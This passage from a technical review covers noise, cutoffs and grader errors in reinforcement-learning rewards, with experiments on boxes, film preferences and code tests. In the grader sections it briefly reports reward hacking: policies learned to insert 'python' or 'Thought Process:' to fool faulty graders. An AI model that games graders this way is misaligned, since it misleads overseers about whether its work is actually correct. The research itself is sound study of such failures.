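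When the reward is the raw score, this problem can also occur away from the cutoff. Suppose all eight attempts have a true score of 0.70, but their recorded scores are 0.67, 0.69, 0.69, 0.70, 0.70, 0.71, 0.71 and 0.73. The standard deviation is 0.017, so the attempt recorded at 0.73 receives an advantage of +1.81 because of noise alone. With a pass/fail reward and a cutoff above 0.73, all eight attempts fail and the noise has no effect.

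Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes this. Without the division, the attempt at 0.73 would receive only +0.03, while a lone lucky pass at the bar would still receive +0.88. The raw score is therefore much less noisy than the pass/fail reward near the bar if the training rule omits the division, and much noisier far from the bar if the rule keeps it. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves more generally that when rewards contain noise, dividing by the standard deviation puts a lower bound on the variance of the update, and that this bound is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. The updates are therefore noisiest on tasks where all the attempts score nearly alike.

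*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested the effect by training a model with and without the division. When the rewards were continuous scores from a learned reward model, removing the division raised the win rate on one set of general instructions from 57.0% to 61.2%, and a creative writing score from 61.1 to 68.1. Removing it made little difference on maths problems with exact pass/fail rewards.

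Dividing by the group's standard deviation can do only limited harm with pass/fail rewards. In a group of eight with both passes and failures, the standard deviation always lies between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling stays within a factor of 1.51 of a constant, as Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*. Fractional rewards have no such limit. Their model recommended films in reply to requests on Reddit, and one of their rewards was the share of human repliers who had named the same film. If 40 people replied and only one of the model's lists contained a film that one of them had named, that list could get the same advantage as one with a film that all 40 had named. Li and colleagues regard this 40-fold case as a worst case. One run with this reward diverged after about 850 steps, but another, with a different model and controls on the length of the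 lists, trained normally.

With pass/fail rewards, dividing by the group's standard deviation can enlarge advantages more in larger groups. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), this division multiplies the advantage of a lone pass by nearly 3 in a group of eight, and by up to 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

### Errors that favour certain outputs

Random noise slows learning because the policy needs more attempts to average it out, but more attempts don't average out an error that depends on what the attempt contains. Gupta and Joshi describe arithmetic experiments in which the grader wrongly passed any answer containing the word "python". The policy learned to write the word, and its true success rate fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound grader. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

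A cutoff can also make unbiased noise bias the reward. Suppose two kinds of output both have a true score of 0.76, but one is measured with noise of 0.05 and the other with noise of 0.02. Their raw scores are equal on average, but at a cutoff of 0.8 the noisier kind passes 21% of the time and the other 2.3%, so training favours the outputs that are harder to measure. The preference reverses when the true score is above the cutoff. At 0.84, the noisier outputs pass 79% of the time and the others 97.7%. A program that usually exceeds its time limit could therefore pass more often if its running time fluctuates a lot.

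### Rounded answers and unreliable tests

Rounding in the answer key produces the same error every time an answer is scored, so the policy learns to round as the key does. If the key gives 3.14 and the tolerance is 0.05%, the exact value of π fails because it differs from 3.14 by 0.0507%. An answer of 3.1385 passes, although it is 0.1% away from π. A reference value with three significant figures can be off by as much as 0.5%, and any tolerance tighter than that can reject correct answers.

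Tolerances can also be too loose. One audit that Gupta and Joshi review found that a maths checker accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or larger. A relative tolerance of 0.01% would have this effect. That tolerance is harmless for a length in metres but accepts wrong answers to counting problems.

Most errors by maths checkers, however, come from notation rather than a numeric cutoff, as when a checker treats 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. On a standard set of maths problems, a rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, which gives a J of 0.90. These errors are no more likely for a near-miss than for a perfect answer.

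With unreliable tests and the usual cutoff of 1.0 for the test pass rate, every correct program scores exactly at the cutoff if no test errs, so a single wrongly failed test reduces its reward to 0. If a program must pass 50 tests and each wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, a correct program has a 0.99^50, or 61%, chance of passing them all and a 39% chance of getting a reward of 0. If the reward were the test pass rate itself, the same errors would lower a correct program's reward by 1% on average.

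The 39% figure assumes that tests fail independently. If a busy server made all 50 tests fail together 1% of the time, only 1% of correct programs would fail. Real failures probably fall between these extremes. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) argues that a test's unreliability depends on the environment it runs in and is not a fixed property of its code. It examined 86 tests of whole applications that had both passed and failed on the same version of the software. The test code and the log together revealed a cause for only 42% of them, so a designer can't count on finding unreliable tests by reading their code.

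Test suites also make the opposite error of passing programs with bugs that no test covers. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests for one set of simple Python problems accepted 15.3% of a model's programs that a larger test suite rejected, though on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

### Timing noise and time limits

Rewards for fast programs show most clearly how measurement noise can change a result near a cutoff. Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, model a recorded running time as the true time multiplied by a random factor, plus a random amount for fixed delays such as waiting for the processor. When tests are short, the added delay causes most of the error. The paper's original tests ran for 0.088 seconds on average, so a delay of a few hundredths of a second could change the result. When the researchers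 timed unchanged programs again on the machines that also ran the training, the programs' rank among human solutions changed by 41 percentage points on average.

They then simulated two ways of using such times to pick the faster of two programs. In each trial, one program was about 20% slower than the other on average. The first way set a time limit, which a program met only if its slowest test finished in time. The second counted the tests on which each program was faster. With 35 short tests and random delays, the time limit picked the faster program hardly more often than guessing would, even with the best limit chosen in hindsight. Counting was clearly more accurate. With 122 longer tests, both methods worked over a much wider range of noise, and counting was still more accurate.

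The time limit fails because one measurement near the limit decides the whole result, and every additional test is another chance for a delay to push a program over the limit. Counting the tests each program wins lets errors on different tests cancel. The simulation only examines how two programs are ranked, so it doesn't show what a policy would learn from either reward.

Chambon and colleagues succeeded in training with a hard cutoff, but only after reducing the noise. They wrote longer tests, ran programs on isolated servers and corrected for changes in the servers' speed. With the ranking method they chose, ranks moved by about 3 percentile points when they repeated the measurements, while strong and weak programs were 47 points apart. A model with 7 billion parameters, rewarded for correct programs that ranked in the fastest 30%, produced such programs in 19.1% of attempts, compared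 with 7.7% after ordinary training on correctness. At a cutoff of 30%, noise of 3 points mainly affects whether programs that rank between roughly 25% and 35% earn the reward.

### Grading models

A language model often grades answers that no program can check. It may give different verdicts on the same answer, especially when the answer is borderline, but Gupta and Joshi's review suggests that predictable errors are the greater danger. On the same maths problems as the rule-based checker above, one grading model wrongly passed 33.6% of bad answers and wrongly failed 16.2% of good ones, for a J of 0.50. In another study, stock phrases that only announce a line of reasoning could get an answer passed, and a policy trained against a susceptible grader learned to write "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. Those outputs were far below the cutoff in quality, so neither a better cutoff nor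 repeated grading would have fixed the problem.

### Training with errors added on purpose

Researchers test how much error a policy can tolerate by flipping some rewards during training and then evaluating the policy with an accurate grader. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 374 short Python problems, each with three tests, and used the share of tests passed as the reward. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns and measured the reward on 90 other problems.

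| Which results flip together | Best score on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| No errors | 0.900 |
| One test, for all attempts in the group | 0.893 |
| All tests, for all attempts in the group | 0.891 |
| All tests, for one attempt | 0.864 |
| One test, for one attempt | 0.854 |

Errors shared by the whole group did little harm. When every result in a group flips, every advantage keeps its size but changes sign, so at an error rate of 10% the average update keeps its direction and 80% of its size. When Plesner and colleagues raised the rate of these errors to 20%, the average loss over two late evaluations was less than 1 point, although the 95% confidence interval included losses of up to 2.9 points. Errors that affected attempts separately caused losses of 3.6 to 4.6 points at a rate of only 10%, though that estimate is rough because there were only two runs per pattern. Measurement noise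 near a cutoff usually affects attempts separately, so the bottom rows of the table are the closer comparison.

Gupta and Joshi collect similar experiments with pass/fail rewards. In one, a model's score on maths problems rose from 4.8% to 72.0% even though the experimenters had flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. Without errors, it reached 75.9%. Another model collapsed when the rewards on 30% of the questions were flipped. In an experiment on code generation, the final score was 20.8 without errors. With J fixed at 0.3, it was 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes. Errors that experimenters didn't introduce can also lower scores. Correcting the false fails of one rule-based checker raised the final score from 51.8 to 54.5.

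None of these experiments made errors more likely near a cutoff. Most spread errors evenly, and the "python" grader made them depend on a word. In the calculation at the start of this section, evenly spread errors removed six times as much signal as the same number of errors near the cutoff, so the experiments may overstate the harm from measurement noise when a policy's scores vary widely. They are less informative when most attempts score close to the cutoff. If the policy's scores also had a spread of 0.02, a quarter of all verdicts would be wrong and the slope would fall by 29%.

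### Reducing the noise

The simplest remedy is to measure again. If four independent measurements are averaged, the noise halves to 0.01. The attempt at 0.81 then passes while the one at 0.79 fails 71% of the time, and the reverse happens 2.5% of the time. Only attempts whose first score lies near the bar need the extra measurements. With 50 unreliable tests, rerunning each failed test once and accepting a pass on the rerun cuts the share of correct programs rejected from 39% to 0.5%, again if failures are independent. But a program that itself works only half the time then passes such a test 75% of the time.

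Repeated measurement helps less when the errors are correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading grading models carried about as much information as two independent ones, so averaging all nine would reduce the noise by a factor of about 1.4, compared with 3 for nine independent models. The gain can be substantial when the measurements differ. In the film recommendation task, the standard method graded each list against one person's reply, and the choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. Averaging the advantages over everyone who replied raised the share of suggested films that the model found by 0.93 percentage points.

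A safety margin reduces false passes but adds false fails. With the cutoff raised to 0.84, an attempt with a true score of 0.80 passes only 2.3% of the time, but an attempt with a true score of 0.84, which used to pass almost always, now passes half the time. This makes sense if false passes do more harm, and the code experiment with J at 0.3 gives modest support for that. For rounded answers, the margin should make the check more lenient instead. Widening the tolerance by the largest possible rounding error, which is 0.16% for a reference of 3.14, ensures that the exact value passes. Similarly, allowing two failures in 50 tests cuts the rejection of correct programs to 1.4%, but lets through programs with a real bug that only one or two tests catch.

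Some methods leave the grading errors in place and adjust the update. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive one that needs only the false-fail rate b, the share of correct attempts that fail. It gives each passing attempt a weight of b and each failing attempt a weight of b − 1. If b is 0.1, the weights are +0.1 and −0.9, so a correct attempt has an average weight of 0. To estimate b, they recheck a sample of the rejected answers with a small model. They use these weights in place of the group-normalised advantage because GRPO's normalisation would cancel any adjustment that only shifts and rescales the rewards.

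This method assumes that all good attempts are equally likely to fail by mistake, which isn't true near a cutoff. With noise of 0.02, an attempt at 0.81 fails 31% of the time and one at 0.90 almost never does, so a single value of b undercorrects the first and overcorrects the second.

A designer can avoid noise in running times by simulating the computer. Ramasubramanian and colleagues rewarded programs for their speedup in gem5, a processor simulator, so that random delays would not be mistaken for improvements. Counting a program's instructions also avoids noise, but Chambon and colleagues point out that the count departs from the time a user waits. Simulation has a milder version of this weakness, since a program that is fast on the simulated processor may be slower on a real one.

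## Experiments that train with different fixed cutoffs

Researchers can test the effect of a cutoff by training the same model several times and changing only the cutoff. If the analysis so far is right, each policy should improve up to its cutoff and not much further, and a policy that starts far below its cutoff should have almost nothing to learn from. The experiments below broadly fit both predictions, though only one is careful enough to be convincing on its own.

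### Good at the training cutoff, poor above it

In a careful experiment, Ramasubramanian and colleagues trained an image-recognition network to draw a box around the main object in photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection. The network picks each of the box's two centre coordinates, its width and its height from 50 evenly spaced values. Some runs received a pass/fail reward with a cutoff of 0.5 IoU, some had a cutoff of 0.75, and some received the IoU itself, with all other settings the same. They ran each version with 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 attempts per image and used three random seeds. The table gives the approximate share of unseen photographs on which each policy's most likely box exceeds each of three IoU thresholds.

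| Reward in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Pass/fail at 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| IoU itself | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

The test set has 50,000 photographs, so the sampling error in these shares is about 0.2 percentage points, too small to explain the gaps.

All three policies do equally well at the easiest threshold. The policy trained at 0.5 succeeds less than half as often as the others at 0.75 and almost never at 0.9. The policy trained at 0.75 does about as well as the one trained on the graded reward up to 0.75, but worse above that.

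About 38% of the boxes that pass 0.5 after training at 0.5 also pass 0.75, and about 38% of those that pass 0.75 after training at 0.75 also pass 0.9. The two steps are comparable in difficulty, since the allowed shift for the 100-pixel sliding box falls from 33 pixels to 14 and then to 5. With the graded reward, the corresponding figures are 81% and 62%. Training with a cutoff therefore produces some precision beyond that cutoff, but much less than training with a graded reward. Some extra precision is what one would expect if the policy aims slightly inside the limit so that its scatter causes fewer failures.

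More attempts per image did not close the gap. Ramasubramanian and colleagues found that the pass/fail policies levelled off at the stricter thresholds, while the policy trained with the graded reward kept improving. Extra attempts give a better estimate of how often the policy passes 0.5, but they do not help distinguish a box at 0.55 from one at 0.95.

Training with the stricter cutoff did not visibly reduce performance at the looser one. A designer who needed boxes above 0.5 could have trained at either cutoff, and one who wasn't sure which cutoff would matter later would have done better with 0.75. This result depends on the policy reaching the stricter cutoff often enough to learn from it, and the experiment made that easier than usual. If an attempt passes 0.1% of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 0.8% chance of containing at least one pass, and a group of 1,024 has a 64% chance.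 The pass/fail runs also used an update rule that maximises the logarithm of the pass probability, which gives extra weight to rare passes.

The runs with the graded reward used an extension of the same rule that is identical to it when every reward is 0 or 1, so a difference in rules doesn't explain the table. But the choice of rule does matter for the wider question. GRPO trained on the raw IoU with 1,024 attempts per image produced a smaller share of boxes above 0.5 than the extended rule did with 16. So by that measure, a hard cutoff with the log-based rule did better than a graded reward with GRPO.

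Some of the failures at 0.9 come from the limited choice of box centres rather than from the reward. A square object that covers a tenth of the photograph is about 32% as wide as the photograph, and the nearest available centre can be off by 1% of the photograph's size in each direction. In the worst case, the best box the network can draw has an IoU of about 0.88. This limit is the same for all three policies, so it lowers every result in the column but doesn't explain the differences between them.

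### A sweep in which only the middle cutoff worked

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) got a much less orderly result in *OPERA*. Their system takes a description, which may combine text, speech, a sound and a reference picture, and outlines the object it describes in every frame of a video. A 7-billion-parameter language model rewrites the description, picks one frame and draws a box around the object. A separate program then turns the box into an outline and tracks the object through the video.

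They trained the box-drawing step with GRPO for 4,000 steps, with eight attempts per input. Correct formatting could earn up to 0.2 of the reward. The other 0.8 depended on an F1 score, which combines the share of predicted boxes that are correct with the share of true boxes that the model found. A predicted box counted as correct if its IoU with a true box reached the cutoff. They tried three cutoffs and do not mention repeat runs. The test score, from 0 to 100, averages the overlap of the outlined regions and the accuracy of their edges on 6,791 test samples. They used this graded measure for all three cutoffs.

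| Cutoff | Test score | Training reward | Largest enclosing box that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 26.7 | Ends near 0.75 | 3.3 times the target's area |
| 0.5 | 53.3 | Rises steadily from 0.48 to 0.80 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 21.0 | Stays near 0.20 for the first 1,500 steps | 1.4 times |

Ni and colleagues attribute the failure at 0.3 to oversized boxes. If a predicted box completely encloses the target, the IoU is the target's area divided by the box's area. Such a box passes a cutoff c if its area is at most 1/c times the target's, which gives the values in the last column. For a target of 100 by 100 pixels, the box can extend 41 pixels beyond the target on every side at a cutoff of 0.3, 21 pixels at 0.5 and 10 pixels at 0.7.

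A loose cutoff can make such boxes the best choice for a policy that can't locate the target precisely. Suppose the target is 100 pixels wide and the policy predicts its height and vertical position correctly, but the predicted horizontal position is equally likely to be off by any amount up to 100 pixels either way. A box of the right size then passes a cutoff of 0.3 in 54% of cases. A box 300 pixels wide always contains the target, so it has an IoU of 1/3 and passes every time. With the raw IoU as the reward, the wide box would do slightly worse, averaging 0.33 compared with 0.39 for the box of the right size.

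Widening the box helps less at stricter cutoffs. In the same example, the best possible widening raises the pass rate from 33% to 50% at a cutoff of 0.5, but only from 18% to 21% at 0.7. In general, at a cutoff of c, widening the box multiplies the tolerated horizontal error by (1 + c)/(2c), which is 2.2 at a cutoff of 0.3 and 1.2 at 0.7.

The oversized-box explanation is plausible, but the training rewards don't fit it well. The 0.3 run earned a reward of only about 0.75, while the 0.5 run earned 0.80 under its stricter cutoff. Every box that passes 0.5 also passes 0.3, so the policy from the 0.5 run would have earned at least 0.80 under the looser cutoff. A policy that had learned to exploit the looser cutoff should have scored higher than 0.75. The 0.3 run therefore seems to have been poorly optimised as well, and a single run can't show whether that would happen again.

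Ni and colleagues blame a shortage of passes for the poor result at the 0.7 cutoff. The reward curve supports this because it stays near 0.20, which the model could earn by formatting its answers perfectly even if almost none of its boxes passed. However, poorer formatting with a few passes would produce the same curve.

A shortage of passes explains why a policy fails to improve, but not why both of these policies got worse. The untrained model scores 37.9, which is 11 points above the policy trained with a cutoff of 0.3 and 17 points above the one trained with 0.7. The true loss is probably larger, because the 37.9 appears to come from a version without the rewriting and frame-selection stages, and adding those stages to the trained model raised its score by 11.2 points.

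The formatting reward may account for some of the damage. Suppose all eight boxes in a group miss the cutoff, seven of the answers have perfect formatting and one earns half the formatting reward. The rewards are 0.20 for the seven and 0.10 for the other. After GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, the advantages are +0.38 and −2.65, the same as if one answer had failed the whole task and the other seven had succeeded. Giving formatting a small weight therefore doesn't shrink its effect on the update when the answers differ only in formatting reward. Ni and colleagues saw a similar decline when they kept the cutoff at 0.5 and increased formatting's share of the reward. The test score fell from 53.3 with a share of 20% to 37.4 with 40% and 25.0 with 60%.

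The same model draws the boxes, rewrites the description and helps choose the frame. A training run that harmed its general abilities would therefore also lower the test score by worsening its work at all three stages, including those that have no cutoff.

Ni and colleagues call the cutoff the most sensitive setting in their training, because changing it moved the test score by 32.3 points. That claim seems too strong, since it rests on three runs and training also collapsed when they changed a different setting. The result is stronger evidence that a cutoff of 0.5 worked here than of how much worse the other two are. They also compared the cutoffs on the same samples they used for their final results, which would slightly favour whichever cutoff they adopted.

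### When the test cutoff moves with the training cutoff

*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trains a language model to work out a user's taste in films, expressed as a list of numbers, by asking which of two films the user prefers. The graded score is the cosine similarity between the model's estimate and the true list, and it equals 1 when the two point in the same direction. The model earns a reward of 1 if the similarity exceeds a cutoff.

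The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model at four cutoffs with PPO, a policy-gradient method that uses a second network to estimate the baseline. They also trained it with their own addition to PPO, which ends a training conversation early when the model's estimate moves away from the truth for two turns in a row.

| Cutoff | Largest angle that passes | PPO | PPO with early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
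| 0.85 | 32° | 55.3% | 63.0% |
| 0.88 | 28° | 42.0% | 49.0% |
| 0.90 | 26° | 33.7% | 37.7% |
| 0.95 | 18° | 4.3% | 3.7% |

The table's percentages are pass rates, and the test in each row seems to have used the same cutoff as the training. The study's main results use a test cutoff of 0.88 and match the 0.88 row exactly, and Zou and colleagues describe the other rows as a check on how sensitive the measure is to its threshold. If the test cutoff did change with each row, the pass rate would fall as the cutoff rose even if all four policies were identical, so the drop alone would not show that strict cutoffs ruin training.

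The bell curve from the mathematical analysis gives a rough estimate of how much the pass rate would fall if the cutoff rose but the policy stayed the same. If a single policy produced similarities with a mean of 0.862 and a spread of 0.09, it would pass 55.3% of the time at a cutoff of 0.85, 42.1% at 0.88 and 33.6% at 0.90. These rates almost exactly match the first three PPO results, but the match is weaker evidence than it looks because the mean and spread were chosen to fit just those three results. Still, the fall from 55% to 34% could have happened without the cutoff affecting learning at all.

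Unlike in the other rows, PPO fell well short of the prediction in the last row, reaching a pass rate of 4.3% at a cutoff of 0.95, where the same curve predicts 16%. Using angles instead of similarities lowers the prediction only to 13%. Early stopping shows a similar shortfall, with a predicted rate of about 17% and an actual rate of 3.7%. Some of the gap may come from the shape of the curve, since similarities can't exceed 1 and the real distribution probably thins out sooner near the top than the curve does.

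The other likely cause is that the model learned very little when trained with a cutoff of 0.95. Before training, it passed 23.7% of the time at a cutoff of 0.88. If its scores had the same spread of 0.09, it would have passed about 7% of the time at 0.95, close to the trained model's pass rate.

Early stopping gained 7.7 points at a cutoff of 0.85, 7 points at 0.88 and 4 points at 0.90, and lost 0.7 points at 0.95. The stopping rule uses the graded similarity, so it restores some of the information the cutoff discards. It can remove unhelpful turns from a conversation, but it can't supply a reward when no conversation passes. The loss at 0.95 means little, because it would amount to two cases in a test set of 300, a size consistent with all the percentages.

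Zou and colleagues chose a cutoff of 0.88 from what they call a robust middle range. They warn that below about 0.80 the model would earn the reward almost all the time, but they report no run with a cutoff below 0.85, and at 0.85 nearly half the test cases still failed. On the fitted curve, a cutoff of 0.80 gives a pass rate of about 75%, which would still leave plenty of failures to learn from. A looser cutoff might have trained the model just as well.

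The choice of training method had an effect of similar size. With the cutoff fixed at 0.88, the model passed 42.0% of the time with PPO, 51.7% with GRPO and 59.0% with GSPO, a related method that also compares groups of attempts. This 17-point spread is larger than the 13-point difference between the PPO results at cutoffs of 0.85 and 0.88.

### A cutoff-aware reward with no clear effect

In *Think Before You Locate*, Dukre, Kolli and colleagues (2026) trained a model to draw boxes on sets of related medical scans, for example around what changed between two scans of the same patient. They first trained it on written explanations of correct answers, after which 82.4% of its boxes reached an IoU of 0.5. They then tried to improve it with GRPO.

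One version combined a reward that took the pass threshold into account with training balanced across question types. On a development set of 1,385 examples, it raised the mean IoU by 0.36 points (95% interval −0.16 to 0.89) and the share of boxes reaching an IoU of 0.5 by 0.94 points (−0.07 to 1.95). The gains disappeared when the researchers changed the prompt's formatting.

Averaged over three seeds, ordinary GRPO with the raw IoU and a formatting reward gained even less on the same set, 0.06 points of mean IoU and 0.24 points on the share reaching an IoU of 0.5. The larger of the threshold-aware version's two estimated gains is on the measure that uses the threshold, as one would expect. But the balancing changed at the same time, so even a clear improvement would not have shown that the reward was responsible. The intervals also reflect only the choice of test examples, and a second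 training run could differ by more than they suggest.

Small differences between rewards are easy to confuse with the effects of set-up mistakes. In early experiments by Dukre and colleagues, GRPO seemed to lower scores by 3 to 5 points. The cause was an exported setting that made the model process the scans at a lower resolution, and the drop vanished when they restored the original setting. A similar error in one arm of a cutoff sweep would have an effect several times larger than the overall gains from either reward.

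They also sampled eight attempts on each of 128 training questions from the four hardest types. Of these attempts, 67.7% reached an IoU of 0.5. If every question had been equally hard, all eight attempts would have failed on about one question in 8,000. But all eight failed on 20 of the 128 questions, so a pass/fail reward at 0.5 would give no signal on those 20.

### Strict cutoffs also make passes scarce

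A higher cutoff requires a better attempt to pass and also makes passes rarer, so a poor result at a strict cutoff could come from either effect.

For boxes, raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.75 makes passes much rarer. The allowed sideways shift falls from 33% of the box's width to 14%, and the range of acceptable widths narrows from 0.5–2 times the true width to 0.75–1.33 times. The limits on vertical position and height tighten in the same way. Each of the four tolerances shrinks by more than half, so if attempts scatter widely around the target, passes become very roughly 16 times rarer or more.

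The starting policies suggest that the main problem is a scarcity of passes. In the *OPERA* run at a cutoff of 0.5, an initial reward of 0.48 means the model's F1 score was already between 0.35 and 0.60, depending on how much formatting reward it earned. A reward near 0.20 at a cutoff of 0.7 means an F1 score of at most 0.25 and possibly close to 0. In the film task, training worked at a cutoff that the untrained model passed 24% of the time and apparently failed at one it would have passed about 7% of the time. Strictness itself seems not to be the cause, since the ImageNet policy trained at a cutoff of 0.75 did not suffer in the same way. That policy had many more attempts per image and a rule that made the most of rare passes.

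These comparisons involve different tasks, models and training rules, so they are only suggestive. A direct test would give both runs the same chance of getting at least one pass in each group of attempts. Suppose a policy passes 35% of the time at the looser cutoff and 3% at the stricter one. A group of eight contains at least one pass 97% of the time at the looser cutoff, and the stricter one would need a group of about 113 to match it. If the strict run then caught up, the problem was too few passes. Another method, which needs less compute, is to start the strict run from a policy that has already learned to pass the looser cutoff. This is close to what researchers do when they raise the cutoff during training.

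Repeat runs matter most when results are as erratic as those of Ni and colleagues. Two more runs at each of their cutoffs would show whether 0.3 and 0.7 reliably do harm or whether training sometimes collapses at any cutoff. Zou and colleagues also report that with plain reinforcement learning, rewards on their tasks tended to collapse after partial progress, so a single PPO run at 0.95 may have failed for reasons unrelated to its cutoff.

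Fixing the moving test is easier because it requires no extra training. Researchers can score every policy at every cutoff, as Ramasubramanian and colleagues did, or report the mean graded score. For the film task, the four policies' average similarity scores would show whether the policy trained at 0.90 had learned more or less than the one trained at 0.85.

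## All tests passed or a share of them: experiments in code generation

Programming tasks usually use the strictest possible cutoff, which requires a program to pass every test. All passing programs have the same test score, so the cutoff hides no differences between them except in qualities the tests don't measure, such as speed. But it gets harder to meet as the number of tests grows. Suppose a policy's programs pass each test 98% of the time and failures on different tests are independent. A program then has an 82% chance of passing all 10 tests, a 36% chance with 50 tests and a 13% chance with 100. If the pass rate per test is 90%, these chances fall to 35%, 0.5% and 0.003%.

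Large test suites are normal. *Beyond Binary* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists five public datasets that average between 51 and 100 tests per problem, and its own training problems have between 6 and 1,440. When the reward requires passing every test, adding tests to catch more bugs also makes the reward rarer, even though the cutoff stays at 1.0.

Assuming that a program passes or fails each test independently makes the all-tests-passed rule look harsher than it is, because a program that is too slow for large inputs fails all the large tests and may pass all the small ones. Real test suites also tend to have many easy tests and a few hard ones. Wang and colleagues measured how easy the tests were in TACO, a collection of programming-contest problems, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B before any further training. For 53% of the problems, more than nine tenths of the tests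 were easy enough that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one.

An alternative is to use the share of tests passed as the reward. When every attempt in a group fails at least one test, the rewards usually still differ, which gives the policy something to learn from. Experiments have produced mixed results on whether those differences teach it to write correct programs.

### A controlled comparison

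Li and colleagues ran the most careful comparison. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-4B, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not a reasoning model. They trained all three with GRPO and also trained the distilled model with RLOO, which subtracts the mean reward of the other attempts in the group but does not divide by the standard deviation. Each run lasted 768 updates, with 64 problems per update and 16 attempts per problem, and used the same settings for both rewards. The training set had 3,521 problems and the test set had 403.

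| Model and training rule | Pass@1, pass/fail | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, pass/fail | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, GRPO | 40.6 | 40.9 | 57.6 | 55.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B, RLOO | 41.0 | 40.8 | 58.8 | 57.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4 | 44.2 | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9 | 22.8 | 30.5 | 28.8 |

On pass@1, the two rewards are nearly equal in three rows, and pass/fail is ahead by 2.2 points in the fourth. On pass@16, pass/fail is ahead in all four rows, by 1.7 to 2.3 points, but no single row is convincing. In the first row, the pass/fail policy solved 231 test problems at least once in 16 attempts, and the partial-credit policy solved 224. Only one of the two policies solved each of 23 problems, pass/fail 15 of them and partial credit 8, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. Four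 rows in the same direction are somewhat better evidence of a small loss from partial credit.

A possible reason is that a pass/fail reward encourages a wider spread of outcomes below the passing threshold, which helps when only one of 16 attempts has to succeed. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

In the first row's setting, the pass-rate policy was clearly ahead at the start of training but lost its lead later. Under RLOO, the early lead was much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the differences between partly correct programs when full passes are scarce. For example, if 15 programs pass 50% of the tests and one passes 52%, the last one gets an advantage of +3.87 under GRPO and +0.02 under RLOO.

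The first model also learned to solve almost the same problems under both rewards. On the training set, the two policies agreed on 97% of the problems, and the 97 disagreements split 52 to 45. If partial credit had helped the model learn problems that were too hard under the all-tests rule, there should have been a visible group that only the pass-rate policy could solve.

Li and colleagues tried two refinements on the same model. One gave more weight to harder tests and reached 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 updates and pass/fail for the remaining 512. It reached 40.6% and 57.8%, practically the same as pass/fail throughout, so the head start from the pass rate had no lasting benefit.

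### Why more signal did not mean more progress

The policy often received partial credit, which counts against the explanation that the pass rate is hardly graded in practice because most programs pass either every test or none. Li and colleagues looked at the groups in which at least two attempts had different rewards. In 77.5% of these groups, the attempts had three or more different scores, and 47.2% of all the scores in these groups were strictly between 0 and 1.

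They then tested whether the resulting updates made correct programs more likely. They took an early checkpoint from a pass-rate run and collected 392 problems on which none of the 16 attempts passed every test. A stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, supplied a correct reference program for each. For every problem, they applied one small GRPO update from the 16 failed attempts and measured how much it changed the log-probability of the reference program, which a useful update should increase.

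The changes clustered tightly around zero. A pass/fail reward would have produced no change at all because every attempt had failed, so partial credit gave only slightly more guidance. When Li and colleagues added a correct program to each group and gave it a reward of 1, the reference became noticeably more likely under both kinds of reward.

That last comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The added program was a rewritten version of the reference, so the two would have shared much of their logic and probably much of their text, and an update towards one would make the other more likely. The probe also measures a single reference written by a different model, and a policy could move towards correct programs in its own style without making that reference more likely. The checkpoint also came from early training, when the pass-rate policy was learning faster. That early lead came either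 from many tiny improvements adding up or from groups that already contained a full pass.

To find out why the group update was so weak, Li and colleagues repeated the probe one attempt at a time on 20 randomly chosen problems. In many groups, some attempts raised the probability of the reference and others lowered it, so the effects partly cancelled. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so every update encourages some programs and discourages others. Because programs for the same problem resemble each other, some cancellation is unavoidable. The important question is whether the update encourages the right programs.

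For this they asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the reference and name its main fault. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the reference and a small patch could plausibly fix it. They counted it as harmful if it used a different core algorithm, relied on a heuristic that happened to suit the tests, or was too slow. The results were:

- 318 of the 392 problems had both helpful and harmful attempts. In 116 of these (36.5%), the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.
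- In 225 of the 392 (57.4%), the update reinforced at least one harmful program while discouraging at least one helpful one.

A group counts towards the 57.4% if it has even one mismatched pair among its 16 attempts, so the reward can still rank most of the group sensibly. The figure also depends on the judge and its prompt. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with other prompts and with GPT-5.4, and across all eight combinations it ranged from 21.5% to the original 57.4%, with the next highest at 41.9%. The original prompt included each program's pass rate, which could have influenced the judge's verdicts.

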